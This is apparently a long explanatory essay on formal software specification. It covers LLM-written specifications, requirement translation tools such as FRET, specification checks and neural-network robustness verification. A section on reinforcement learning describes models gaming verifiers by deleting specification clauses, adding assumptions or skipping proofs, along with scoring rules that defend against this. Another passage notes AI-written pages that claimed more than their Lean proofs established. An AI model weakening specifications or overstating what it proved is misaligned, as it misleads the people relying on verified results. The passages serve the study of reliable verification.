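| Unfaithful, but verification fails anyway | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled: describes the program's wrong behavior, and verification succeeds | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak: demands too little, and verification succeeds | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclear | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

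Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the programs, according to an automatic method that ran test cases. The true share is probably higher for GPT-5.5, because its specifications were often too complex for this method to classify. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic method found 7. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning mode.

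The misled specifications have the same bugs as the code, which is the danger seL4's cynic raised. They outnumber the weak specifications for all three models. In these cases, the models were given the requirement but wrote specifications that matched the program instead.

The share of programs that pass verification can be a misleading measure of specification quality. For 500 correct programs, the models' specifications led to a successful proof 22.7 percent of the time when the models saw only the program, and 18.5 percent when they also saw the task. One task asks for the number of cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and gains a ring of cells at each step. The program computes 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it copied this formula into the specification, and Frama-C verified it immediately. When it also saw the task, it described the diamond ring by ring, and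 Frama-C could not prove that the formula gives the same number. The ring-by-ring specification is more useful because it would expose a program with the wrong formula. A better prover could complete the proof by induction on n.

### Understanding a requirement without formalizing it

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models could judge the programs without writing formulas. They used a method called HoarePrompt, in which a model works through a program in ordinary language, notes what is true at each point, and then decides whether the program does what the task asks. On 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5 percent of the correct ones and only 6.4 percent of the wrong ones. It evidently interpreted most of the tasks correctly but lacked the skill to express them in ACSL in a form that Frama-C could prove. The Lean results suggest that this skill is improving quickly.

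Contest tasks, however, are unusually complete. Their writers state the permitted inputs and the required output because thousands of strangers have to solve the tasks without asking questions. The washing machine's maker wrote one sentence and did not think about a broken pump. Skill with formulas would not reveal what the maker wants in that case, but a translator who knows that pumps get blocked would be more likely to ask.

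## Whether the translation needs a general world model

People who say that translating requirements takes knowledge of the world could mean three different things:

- Some knowledge from outside mathematics has to go into the specification.
- The translator needs broad knowledge, such as people get from living and language models get from reading, because nobody can say in advance which facts will matter.
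- The knowledge has to be in the same system as the prover.

Only the last would rule out a useful proof-only AI, since otherwise somebody else could write the specification.

### An infusion pump that must alert the nurse

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein. Suppose a hospital wants a pump that must "alert the nurse promptly" when something blocks the tube. Each word depends on facts about hospitals:

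- *Alert* could mean that the pump makes a noise or that the nurse notices it. The pump controls only the noise, so Φ can require no more than that. E then has to include the assumption that somebody hears it, which may be false if the door is closed or if alarms go off all day and nurses have learned to ignore them.
- *The nurse* is whoever is looking after the patient at that moment, which changes with shifts and breaks. A patient at home may have no nurse.
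- *Promptly* depends on the drug. Some drugs that keep up blood pressure wear off within minutes, so a five-minute delay could be fatal, while it hardly matters for a slow saline drip. It also matters when the clock starts. At low flow rates the pressure in a blocked tube builds up slowly, and the pump may take many minutes to detect the blockage.

Dropping "promptly" in translation makes a requirement much weaker. One of the pump formulas in *Formal Consistency Checking over Specifications in Natural Languages* (2014) requires that if the pump detects a blockage while running automatically, automatic control eventually ends. A pump that stayed under automatic control for a week after detecting a blockage would satisfy this formula. A prover cannot detect the problem, because logic alone doesn't determine that a week is too long.

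So some knowledge of the world has to go into the specification. It is less clear who needs to have it.

### Facts that no word points to

In the example above, a careful translator could ask about each word in the sentence. Other facts are harder to find that way. *Natural Hoare Logic* (2021) quotes a safety requirement for a pump: "The infusion manager shall stop infusion whenever a critical alarm occurs." Stopping a painkiller is usually the safe choice, since too much can stop the patient's breathing. Stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure may be the most dangerous thing the pump can do. The sentence doesn't mention the drug, so a translator who didn't already know that the danger of stopping depends on the drug would have no reason to ask which one the pump delivers.

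Readers also interpret the same word differently. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) gives the example of "real-time" reports on server performance. A system administrator might expect an update every minute, a software engineer every few milliseconds, and a manager once a day, and each would probably think the word was clear.

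A written list of requirements can leave out a lot. In an aircraft engine project described in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) started with 14 requirements from an aerospace company. They had 42 after talking to the company's experts and studying 20 test cases.

Engineers can look for missing facts with a hazard analysis, in which they ask what harm could follow if each part of a system failed. Farrell and colleagues derived all 28 requirements for an inspection robot from such an analysis, and *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applies the approach to a robot that helps people get dressed. A hazard analysis makes the search more systematic, but the people doing it still have to know what can go wrong when a robot pulls a sleeve over someone's arm.

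### How FRET turns a sentence into a formula

The case against broad knowledge is that experts can do this work once and put the results into a restricted language. A translator would then need to know only that language. NASA's FRET is a well-documented example. In FRET, the pump requirement could be:

whenever tube_blocked Pump shall within 10 seconds satisfy alarm_on

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, explain what happens next:

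1. FRET sorts the words into fields. Here they are a condition (whenever tube_blocked), a component (Pump), a timing (within 10 seconds) and a response (satisfy alarm_on). Another field, the scope, can limit a requirement to one operating mode.
2. The kinds of scope, condition and timing together select a template. The original FRET had 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 templates, and a version that also handles probabilities has 560.
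3. FRET looks up the formula stored for that template and inserts the user's names. The result is G(tube_blocked → F≤10 alarm_on), where F≤10 means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds".

None of these steps uses knowledge of pumps. FRET would treat the names the same way if they were *p* and *q*. Its developers needed a thorough knowledge of logic, and even they made mistakes. Tests on randomly generated models showed that, in an early version, some requirements tied to an operating mode imposed no constraint if the mode never ended.

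The user still has to choose the words. If the requirement begins with "upon" instead of "whenever", the alarm has to sound only once after the tube becomes blocked, so a nurse can silence it while fixing the problem. With "whenever", it has to sound again within 10 seconds for as long as the blockage lasts. The better choice depends on how nurses work. If the user leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", and the pump can again take a week to sound the alarm.

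An industrial partner quoted in *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) liked FRET "because it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of requirements. That is a good reason for an engineer to use FRET, but it also means the engineer supplies the knowledge.

EARS is less strict. It offers five sentence patterns, such as "When [trigger], the [system] shall [response]", but gives them no formal meaning. Mavridou and colleagues report that the five patterns cover most high-level requirements. "When the tube is blocked, the pump shall alert the nurse promptly" fits the pattern but doesn't define what counts as alerting the nurse or how soon the pump must do it.

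### What fits into a restricted language

Two FRET projects and the robot study by Tagliaferro and colleagues counted how many requirements they could express:

| Requirements | Expressible | What did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic requirements from research papers, a benchmark and an aerospace company, in FRET | 334 of 391 (85%) | Mostly time limits that FRET's grammar lacks |
| Lung ventilator, in FRET | 121 of 142 (85%) | Among others, conditions that the machine cannot detect |
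| Three robot jobs, as UPPAAL queries | 52 of 71 (73%) | Mostly things that the formal model leaves out |

Another tool, Req2Spec, formalized 71 percent of a set of car requirements from Bosch, according to Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*.

The figure for the probabilistic requirements overstates how well they fit, because Mavridou and colleagues left out requirements that their target logic could not express, and many of the rest were already formulas. Of the 57 that did not fit, 46 needed a kind of time limit that FRET lacks, such as a queue filling up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. A richer grammar could express these limits without any facts about queues. All 21 requirements from the aerospace company fit, but the researchers spent about 30 hours with the company checking that the formulas meant what it intended.

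The ventilator is a better test because its requirements came as an ordinary document. In *FRETting and Formal Modelling*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2024) could not formalize the first requirement, that the machine should support patients who need ventilation and weigh more than 40 kilograms. A doctor decides who needs ventilation, and the machine cannot weigh patients. The researchers also left out 16 requirements about measurements to display, because they would have needed to know more about the sensors and the screen.

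Some requirements fit FRET's templates only after the researchers added to them. One stated that if the ventilator fails its self-test, it must not proceed to ventilation. Read literally, this permanently bans a machine from use after one failed test, so the researchers added "until off". Two others conflicted over when a procedure for reopening parts of the lungs starts. In one it seemed to start at the push of a button, and in the other at the end of a breath. FRET helped the researchers notice such problems, but they could not learn from its templates what the ventilator's designers wanted.

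### Vocabularies built by experts

FRET leaves the user to define names such as *tube_blocked*. Experts can also define these names in advance with a domain ontology, which lists the kinds of things in a field and how they can be related. A hospital ontology might state that pumps deliver drugs to patients and that nurses look after patients. The translator then has to express every requirement in the ontology's terms.

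Problems arise when a requirement mentions a concept that the ontology lacks. *Before Blaming the LLM, Diagnose the Workflow* (Zhang, Daireaux and Alyaev, 2026), which draws on experience with a translator for the drilling industry, warns that a translator may force the missing concept into the nearest available term, producing a valid statement with the wrong meaning. The paper recommends flagging the gap so that experts can extend the ontology. But a translator that knows only the ontology could not reliably notice the gap, because doing so requires understanding the missing concept.

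A language model's general knowledge may not include the conventions of a particular field. Broad knowledge can therefore help a translator notice that something is missing, but the translator may still not know what to write.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested a fixed vocabulary on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. The vocabulary had 85 variables, such as flow rates and alarm states, plus background facts like "a flow rate is never negative". Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated all 64 into formulas that a solver accepted on the first attempt.

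However, when Claude translated each requirement five times, its translations of 12 requirements differed in meaning. For example, two requirements set limits on air in the blood for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" milliliters per minute, so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200. Claude then reworded the 12 requirements until its five translations agreed. This agreement shows that the new wording was clear to Claude, but the wording could still differ from what the manufacturer meant, and Hall and Eiers leave the final check to the user.

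It is hard to judge how well such vocabularies work outside research. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 133 studies of restricted requirement languages. Few of the languages used a domain vocabulary, most had no supporting software, and most had been tried only on small examples or not at all. Industry and researchers had adopted only a few.

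### What happens when a translator gets more knowledge

The most direct experiment would give the same software requirements to a general language model and to a translator trained only on formal mathematics, but nobody seems to have published one. Results on mathematical theorems are a poor substitute. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the main risk in mathematics is changing a statement's meaning, while in software it is writing a weak specification.

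Studies of related tasks have measured how much extra knowledge helps a general model. *Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures* (2026) tested how well a model could match the parts of a system to a standard list of roles. Giving the model stored examples of earlier matches raised its accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points in each of three fields, to 82.6 percent overall. Some of this gain may have come from seeing what a good answer looks like rather than from facts about the field.

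In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025), a model had to find which requirements a proposed change would affect. It found three more when given relevant Wikipedia pages. One change, for instance, mentioned an "EMC guideline" without explaining that EMC stands for electromagnetic compatibility. The model still missed two requirements because finding them took knowledge of how that particular system was built, which no encyclopedia would contain.

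To vary background knowledge, Nair and Anish gave each model three collections of Wikipedia articles, meant to represent a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. They flagged a requirement as ambiguous when the three collections led to different readings. The best model had an average recall of 0.75, so differences in background knowledge seem to predict some misunderstandings. But the "expert" was only a larger collection of Wikipedia articles, and they used small, older models.

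All these experiments added knowledge to models that already had broad knowledge. None took the broad knowledge away, so they can't show how much worse a translator would do without it. Newcomb and Ochoa plan a test that would come closer, in which they give models the correct basic statements in advance, such as *locked* and *drained* for the washing machine, so that the models only have to translate the logic. If most errors then disappeared, a narrow translator might be enough for that step.

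So far, the evidence that translators need broad knowledge depends on where the translation starts. FRET translates a completed template without any knowledge of the world. When the translation starts from a customer's own sentence, the systems described here rely on a person or a general language model to interpret it. This may be because broad knowledge is necessary, but it may also be because general models are easy to get and narrow vocabularies are slow to build.

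### Keeping the translator and the prover apart

There is much less support for the claim that the knowledge has to be in the same system as the prover. Hall and Eiers used Claude to translate and a separate solver, Z3, to check the results. Z3 has no built-in information about dialysis. Tagliaferro and colleagues likewise kept Gemini separate from UPPAAL.

The division can also come earlier. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a language model breaks a requirement down into a structured form, and fixed rules turn that form into temporal logic. Mavridou and colleagues found in one project that translating requirements into FRET's restricted English first gave more accurate formulas than translating directly. They give no figures of their own, and the 18 to 43 percent gain they cite comes from a study of translating computer code.

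Separate systems do need to exchange information. Hall and Eiers gave Claude 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and used Z3 to check the answers against the formal requirements. With no feedback, 55.4 percent of the answers were eventually correct. Telling Claude which requirements it had violated raised the figure to 80 percent, and adding a specific counterexample raised it to 98.5 percent. "Correct" here means consistent with the formulas, which could themselves be wrong. Still, a solver with no medical knowledge could correct a model that had some by sending it only a list of values for the variables.

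A counterexample can include only things the vocabulary can name. Hall and Eiers put one deliberate error into each of the 64 requirements, and comparing the formulas exposed 63 of the errors. The remaining error made no difference that could be expressed with the 85 variables. Similarly, a prover could find a situation in which the infusion pump's alarm sounds too late, but not one in which a nurse is behind a closed door, unless someone had already put the door into the model.

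## Finding errors in a specification

A prover can find some errors in a specification on its own, because contradictions and empty statements are logical faults. Other errors show up only when someone compares the specification with known cases, a working system or what people in the field know. VERIMED, Hall and Eiers's tool for auditing dialysis requirements, relies mainly on logical checks.

### Checks that a prover can run

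A dialysis machine passes a patient's blood through a filter, with a warm fluid on the other side of a membrane. One requirement is that if the fluid is colder than 33 °C, the machine must sound an alarm and disconnect the filter from the fluid. With t for the temperature, this becomes

t < 33 → (alarm on and filter disconnected)

The simplest check is for satisfiability, in which a solver searches for one situation where all the statements in a specification hold. If there is none, the statements contradict each other. But this check can miss conflicts. Suppose one requirement is that an alarm must sound when the fluid temperature t is below 33 °C, and another bans alarms altogether. Both hold at 36 °C with the alarm off, because the first applies only to colder fluid. The solver finds the conflict only if someone also has it assume that t is below 33 °C.

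A vacuity test looks for requirements that are met trivially, often because their condition can never occur. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues' finding that typically 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model. Vacuity tests are now a standard step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

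When Hall and Eiers ran VERIMED on their 64 dialysis requirements, it found no contradictions or vacuous requirements, but it found two that were redundant because the other requirements already guaranteed them. One of these makes the blood pump stop if the pressure in a vein line falls below a limit. Another requirement states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so the pump would never have to stop. The vacuity test missed this because it compared each condition only with background facts, not with the other requirements. The 22.5 mmHg margin may have been a rule for setting the limit that someone wrote as a fact about the patient. A solver can identify the two requirements, but an engineer has to decide which one is wrong.

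A prover can also test whether a specification has the consequences that people expect. A good specification of sorting should imply that the output is as long as the input. The specification "the output is in order" doesn't imply this, so the failed proof would reveal that something is missing. The seL4 team learned about hidden channels in much the same way when it tried to prove confidentiality. A proof-only AI could derive many consequences, but somebody else would have to say which ones to expect.

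In mutation testing, an engineer alters the program and tries again to prove that it meets the specification. If a sorting program still passes after being changed to return an empty list, the specification is too weak. A proof-only AI could try thousands of alterations, as is done in trials with planted bugs, but it could not always interpret the results. An altered program might put invoices with equal dates in a different order, and only the clerk who uses it knows whether that matters. A failed proof is also ambiguous because the fault may lie in the specification or in the prover, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out.

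### A reversed alarm

One of the errors that Hall and Eiers planted reversed the cold-fluid requirement, so that cold fluid must not lead to an alarm or a disconnection:

t < 33 → (alarm off and filter connected)

Suppose a program never sounds the alarm and never disconnects the filter. It meets this specification, and the specification passes every logical check:

| Check | Result for the reversed requirement |
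|---|---|
| Can it hold? | Yes, for example at 36 °C with the alarm off |
| Can its condition occur? | Yes, at 30 °C |
| Can a machine violate it? | Yes, by sounding the alarm at 30 °C |
| Does it imply that a machine with cold fluid never disconnects the filter silently? | Yes, because the machine never disconnects the filter at all when the fluid is cold |
| Does a second translation of the same reversed sentence agree? | Yes |
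| Does the proof fail if the program is altered to sound the alarm at 30 °C? | Yes, as it should for a specification that constrains the alarm |

If someone had asked the prover to show a different expected consequence, that the alarm sounds at 30 °C, the proof would have failed and exposed the error. But that person would have had to know that cold fluid is dangerous.

None of the planted errors made the requirements contradict each other, so VERIMED had to compare the altered formulas with the originals to catch them. This comparison is useful when someone edits a trusted specification, but a new project has no such original.

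### Equivalence to a reference

Comparing repeated translations, which exposed ambiguous dialysis requirements, can also expose errors if two people or models translate independently. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because both translators may have made the same mistake. VERIMED also translated its formulas back into English and then into formulas again. All 64 final formulas were equivalent to the originals, but an accurate round trip would also preserve an error like the reversed alarm.

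*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used equivalence to grade AI systems on 161 short programming tasks. A system reads a task in English, writes a specification in Lean and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification that a person wrote. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. Each reference took people an average of 25 minutes to write and another 15 to peer-review. The best systems completed one of the 161 tasks.

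In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with newer AI agents and traced many of the failures to flaws in the benchmark. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong, and Thakur and colleagues accepted all of these findings. For another 13 tasks, the English description had a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. Over several runs, agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote seemingly valid specifications for 159 tasks, but could prove equivalence to the reference for only 67. The agents judged validity themselves, and the researchers inspected those judgments.

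Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contained mistakes in using Lean. In 15 tasks, the reference had "P and Q" where it needed "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest entry" would become "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest entry". No program can satisfy this for an empty list. A proof-only AI could find such errors by looking for inputs that have no acceptable output. But 21 references reflected misreadings of the English description, and a prover that never saw the description could not have found those errors.

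Equivalence proofs can also be vacuous. CLEVER's theorem states that a program meets one specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the other on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, the theorem is true however much the specifications differ. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that meets each of them.

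Trying to write a verified program exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For most of the others, the agents proved a program correct against the faulty specification, especially when the error made the specification too weak.

### Known cases and working systems

Programming contests supply cases with known answers. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used 581 tasks from the contest site Codeforces to test specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One of their examples is a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, with −1 as the answer if the number is absent. A specification of this task can go wrong in four ways:

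- It allows too few inputs. If each entry must be larger than the one before, the specification rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.
- It allows too many inputs. If it checks only the list's length, it accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3.
- It allows too few outputs. If it has no place for −1, it rejects the correct answer to a search for 24.
- It allows too many outputs. If any position that holds the number will do, it accepts position 3 for the number 20, although the leftmost 20 is at position 1.

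A specification that allows too many outputs is dangerous because a wrong program can satisfy it. Allowing too few inputs is also dangerous. For example, if the specification allows only lists without repeated entries, the proof doesn't cover lists that have them, and the program may do anything with those.

The researchers turned the specifications into code that could run on test cases, about 230 per task on average. Most of the cases that a specification ought to reject came from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should for 76.6 percent of tasks, but the figure fell to 57.8 percent when they also had to reject everything they should. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8 percent.

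GPT-5.3-Codex also judged its own specifications by reading them, and approved 49 of the 191 (25.7 percent) that had failed a test. A different model might be a better judge, since a model that misread a task while writing a specification may misread it again while judging. Both methods may also have missed other errors, because the 191 include only specifications that failed a test.

A proof-only AI could work out whether a formula accepts a given case, but someone else has to supply the right answer. One case would be enough to expose the reversed alarm, if it recorded that the alarm should sound when a machine's fluid is at 30 °C. Test cases leave out whatever their writers didn't think of, though hacks reduce this problem because many contestants are looking for oversights.

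If a system is already in use, its behavior can supply test cases for its specification. Etcd's specification and Arm's instruction set were tested this way. A hospital's logs could expose the reversed alarm if the fluid had ever become too cold. But they would not show whether the machine had responded correctly, and an unbuilt machine has no logs. A proof-only AI could compare formal records with a specification, but it could not collect the records or decide whether the system or the specification was wrong.

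### Why a prover may weaken the statement

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. If the score depends only on whether a verifier accepts the result, changing the theorem can be the easiest way to earn it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use a program that searches a list of n entries for x and returns n if x is absent. Its specification has three clauses:

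1. The returned position is between 0 and n.
2. If the position is less than n, the entry there is x.
3. No earlier entry is x.

If the model deletes clause 2, a program that always returns 0 passes, since 0 is in the allowed range and no entries come before it. The model could also keep all three clauses but add the assumption that the list is empty, or make the verifier accept clause 2 without proof. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

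Ma and colleagues prevent this by fixing the specification before the model starts. After each attempt, a program extracts the specification from the model's answer and compares it with the original, and another check looks for unproved assumptions. The scores make cheating unprofitable:

| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
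| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No answer | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should show | −2 or less |

With this training, the share of unfamiliar programs that a model could write and verify rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent on one benchmark.

Lean's comparator similarly protects statements by checking a solution against a trusted challenge file. The Lean Language Reference recommends it for any proof that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems also uses comparator to judge solutions.

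Preventing changes to a specification does not help if it was already too weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, some training tasks had specifications that required almost nothing. The model learned to write programs that returned a constant, and the verifier correctly accepted them. In other tasks, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, so the model could call it.

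When a model has to write the specification, nobody can set it beforehand. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a training method that gives no reward for specifications that any program meets, such as one whose only condition is "true". Without this rule, an empty specification that passes could score higher than a useful one whose proof fails. The rule stops only the most obvious evasions, and it would not stop a specification that merely omits clause 2.

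A proof-only AI that must prove exactly the statement it receives cannot weaken that statement, but it can still exploit any weakness the statement's author left in.

### Reading the statement

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, proposes four questions to ask before trusting an AI-written Lean proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes them and applies them to 26 Lean files behind its own AI-written pages. In short, they are:

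1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can do most of the checking for the last three questions, though it may need a large computer. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. To answer the question about matching statements, someone has to understand both versions. All 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files passed checks by six kernels, yet AI agents that read the pages found 13 statements that were stronger than what the files proved.

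Reading a specification can be a lot of work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. For the classification of finite simple groups, according to Xena, Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that they are right. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. A definition that covered too many groups would not make the theorem false, so the proof is weaker evidence against that kind of error.

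Even a correct formal statement does not show that the accompanying paper's argument is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean proof and found that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement, but readers cannot take it as a check of the written argument. Bastounis et al. also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. People and AI systems can resolve many individual ambiguities, so this result does not rule out checking a particular theorem.

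In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the software engineer Alperen Keles (2026) argues that proofs need no outside review, but that definitions and models of the system are hard for people to verify. A bug report is much easier to check than a verification claim, because the report describes one failure and the claim covers every case. Readers used to assume that projects such as seL4 and CompCert had proved something nontrivial, since researchers had staked years of work and their reputations on the result. Now that AI produces so many proofs, Keles wants people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified". He also thinks that some software, such as a user interface, has no single formal notion of correctness.

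CLEVER supports his view that specifications are hard to review, since half of its reference specifications were wrong even though they were short and a second person had reviewed them. But a prover can make the reviewer's job easier by turning a formula into a concrete example of what it requires. For the reversed alarm, it could find the temperature at which the machine's required behavior changes, then show a nurse an example from just below it. With the fluid at 32.9 °C, the specification requires the alarm to be off and the filter to be connected, which the nurse could reject without reading any logic.

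## Norm-ball robustness as a specification for neural networks

A nurse could reject the reversed alarm because the specification has a variable for the temperature of the fluid. A computer stores a photograph as a long list of brightness values, none of which stands for "stop sign" or "pedestrian", and nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of exactly the photographs that show a stop sign. Engineers therefore use neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on thousands or millions of numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the program labels most of a set of examples correctly. Training works without a formula for "stop sign", but a verifier still needs a formula to check the network against. The usual substitute is norm-ball robustness, the property that small changes to an image never change the network's answer.

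### The definition

Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network computes a score for every possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Write Fᵢ(x) for the score of label i, and suppose the answer for x is i. The network is robust at x with radius ε if

for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and every label j other than i: Fᵢ(x') > Fⱼ(x').

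The condition ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε plays the part of E, since it states which inputs the proof covers, and the inequality between the scores is Φ. The images that meet the condition form the ball around x. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of how large a change is. Three are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number in the list.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
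- ℓ0 is how many of the numbers change at all. (It isn't strictly a norm, but researchers use it like one.)

Brightening all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in all three. Verifiers mostly use ℓ∞ because its ball is a box, in which every pixel varies within its own interval regardless of the others.

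Researchers began studying norm-ball robustness after Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changing an image too slightly for people to notice could make a good classifier mislabel it. An input designed to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example.

### How a verifier bounds the outputs

Nobody can test every image in a ball. If each of 784 pixels may stay the same or move up or down by one of its 256 brightness steps, the ball can contain 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits. A verifier instead computes bounds on the network's scores over the whole ball.

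Take a toy network with one input a, which is 0.5 in the original image, and let ε be 0.1. The network has two neurons that use the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The right label's lead over its only rival is

lead = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 0.5) − 0.35

and the network is robust if the lead stays above 0 for every a from 0.4 to 0.6.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The first neuron's value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second's between 0 and 0.1, so the lead is at least 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.05. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that the lead stays positive. It is too low because it combines the first neuron's value at a = 0.4 with the second's at a = 0.6, and a can't have both values at once.

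Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input. When a is between 0.4 and 0.6, the second neuron's value is at most the linear bound 0.5(a − 0.4). The lead is therefore at least a − 0.5(a − 0.4) − 0.35, which simplifies to 0.5a − 0.15. This is at least 0.05 throughout the range, so the lead stays positive, which proves robustness.

When the straight-line bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Here it could treat inputs below 0.5, for which the second neuron outputs 0, separately from the rest. Splitting n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, so the verifier may run out of time.

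### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare their verification tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which two researchers created with Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108. Many of the problems concern norm balls, while others come from fields such as aviation and power grids.

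One set of problems comes from networks that their developer had trained specifically to be easy to certify, which means to prove robust. The developer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. Half of the six networks had the same basic design:

| Images | ε (ℓ∞) | Correct answers | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small color photos, 10 labels) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
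| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 labels) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A radius of 8/255 is about 3 percent of the range from black to white. The network trained for that radius classified far fewer photos correctly than the one trained for 2/255, so training for certification at larger radii greatly reduces accuracy.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of this network, though some let only a single pixel vary. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two small vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters each but a more complicated structure.

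Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), argued that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for such tools. The 2026 results don't contradict that. He also objected that many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, although computers round them. Bentley made a similar mistake with integers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can decide whether a counterexample near the boundary is valid. But the tool in third place, PyRAT, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, so engineers can remove this assumption.

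A "yes" from these tools also deserves less trust than a Lean proof, because the competition doesn't yet require a proof that a separate program could check. One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers hold. The designers of those problems had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may not expose a faulty verifier. ACT may be right, but the organizers penalized ten of its answers on other problems.

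### The same meaning outside the ball, a different one inside

In a 28 × 28 pixel image, the digit 1 can be drawn as a white bar, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black background. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, the image still shows a 1, but 20 pixels along the bar's left edge change from white to black and 20 along its right edge change from black to white.

| Measure | Size of the one-pixel shift | For comparison |
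|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.4, a large radius for certifying digit classifiers |
| ℓ2 | √40, or about 6.3 | 2, a radius for training robust digit classifiers |
| ℓ0 | 40 pixels | About 26 pixels, the average change with which one attack turned a digit into another |

The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is at most 1, so by this measure the shifted bar is as far from the original as the original's photographic negative is. For any picture, the ℓ∞ size of a one-pixel shift is the largest brightness difference between neighboring pixels in the direction of the shift, ignoring the picture's border. A ball of radius 8/255 around the original therefore contains the shifted picture only if no two such neighbors differ by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Almost any photograph with a sharp edge has neighbors that differ by more than this.

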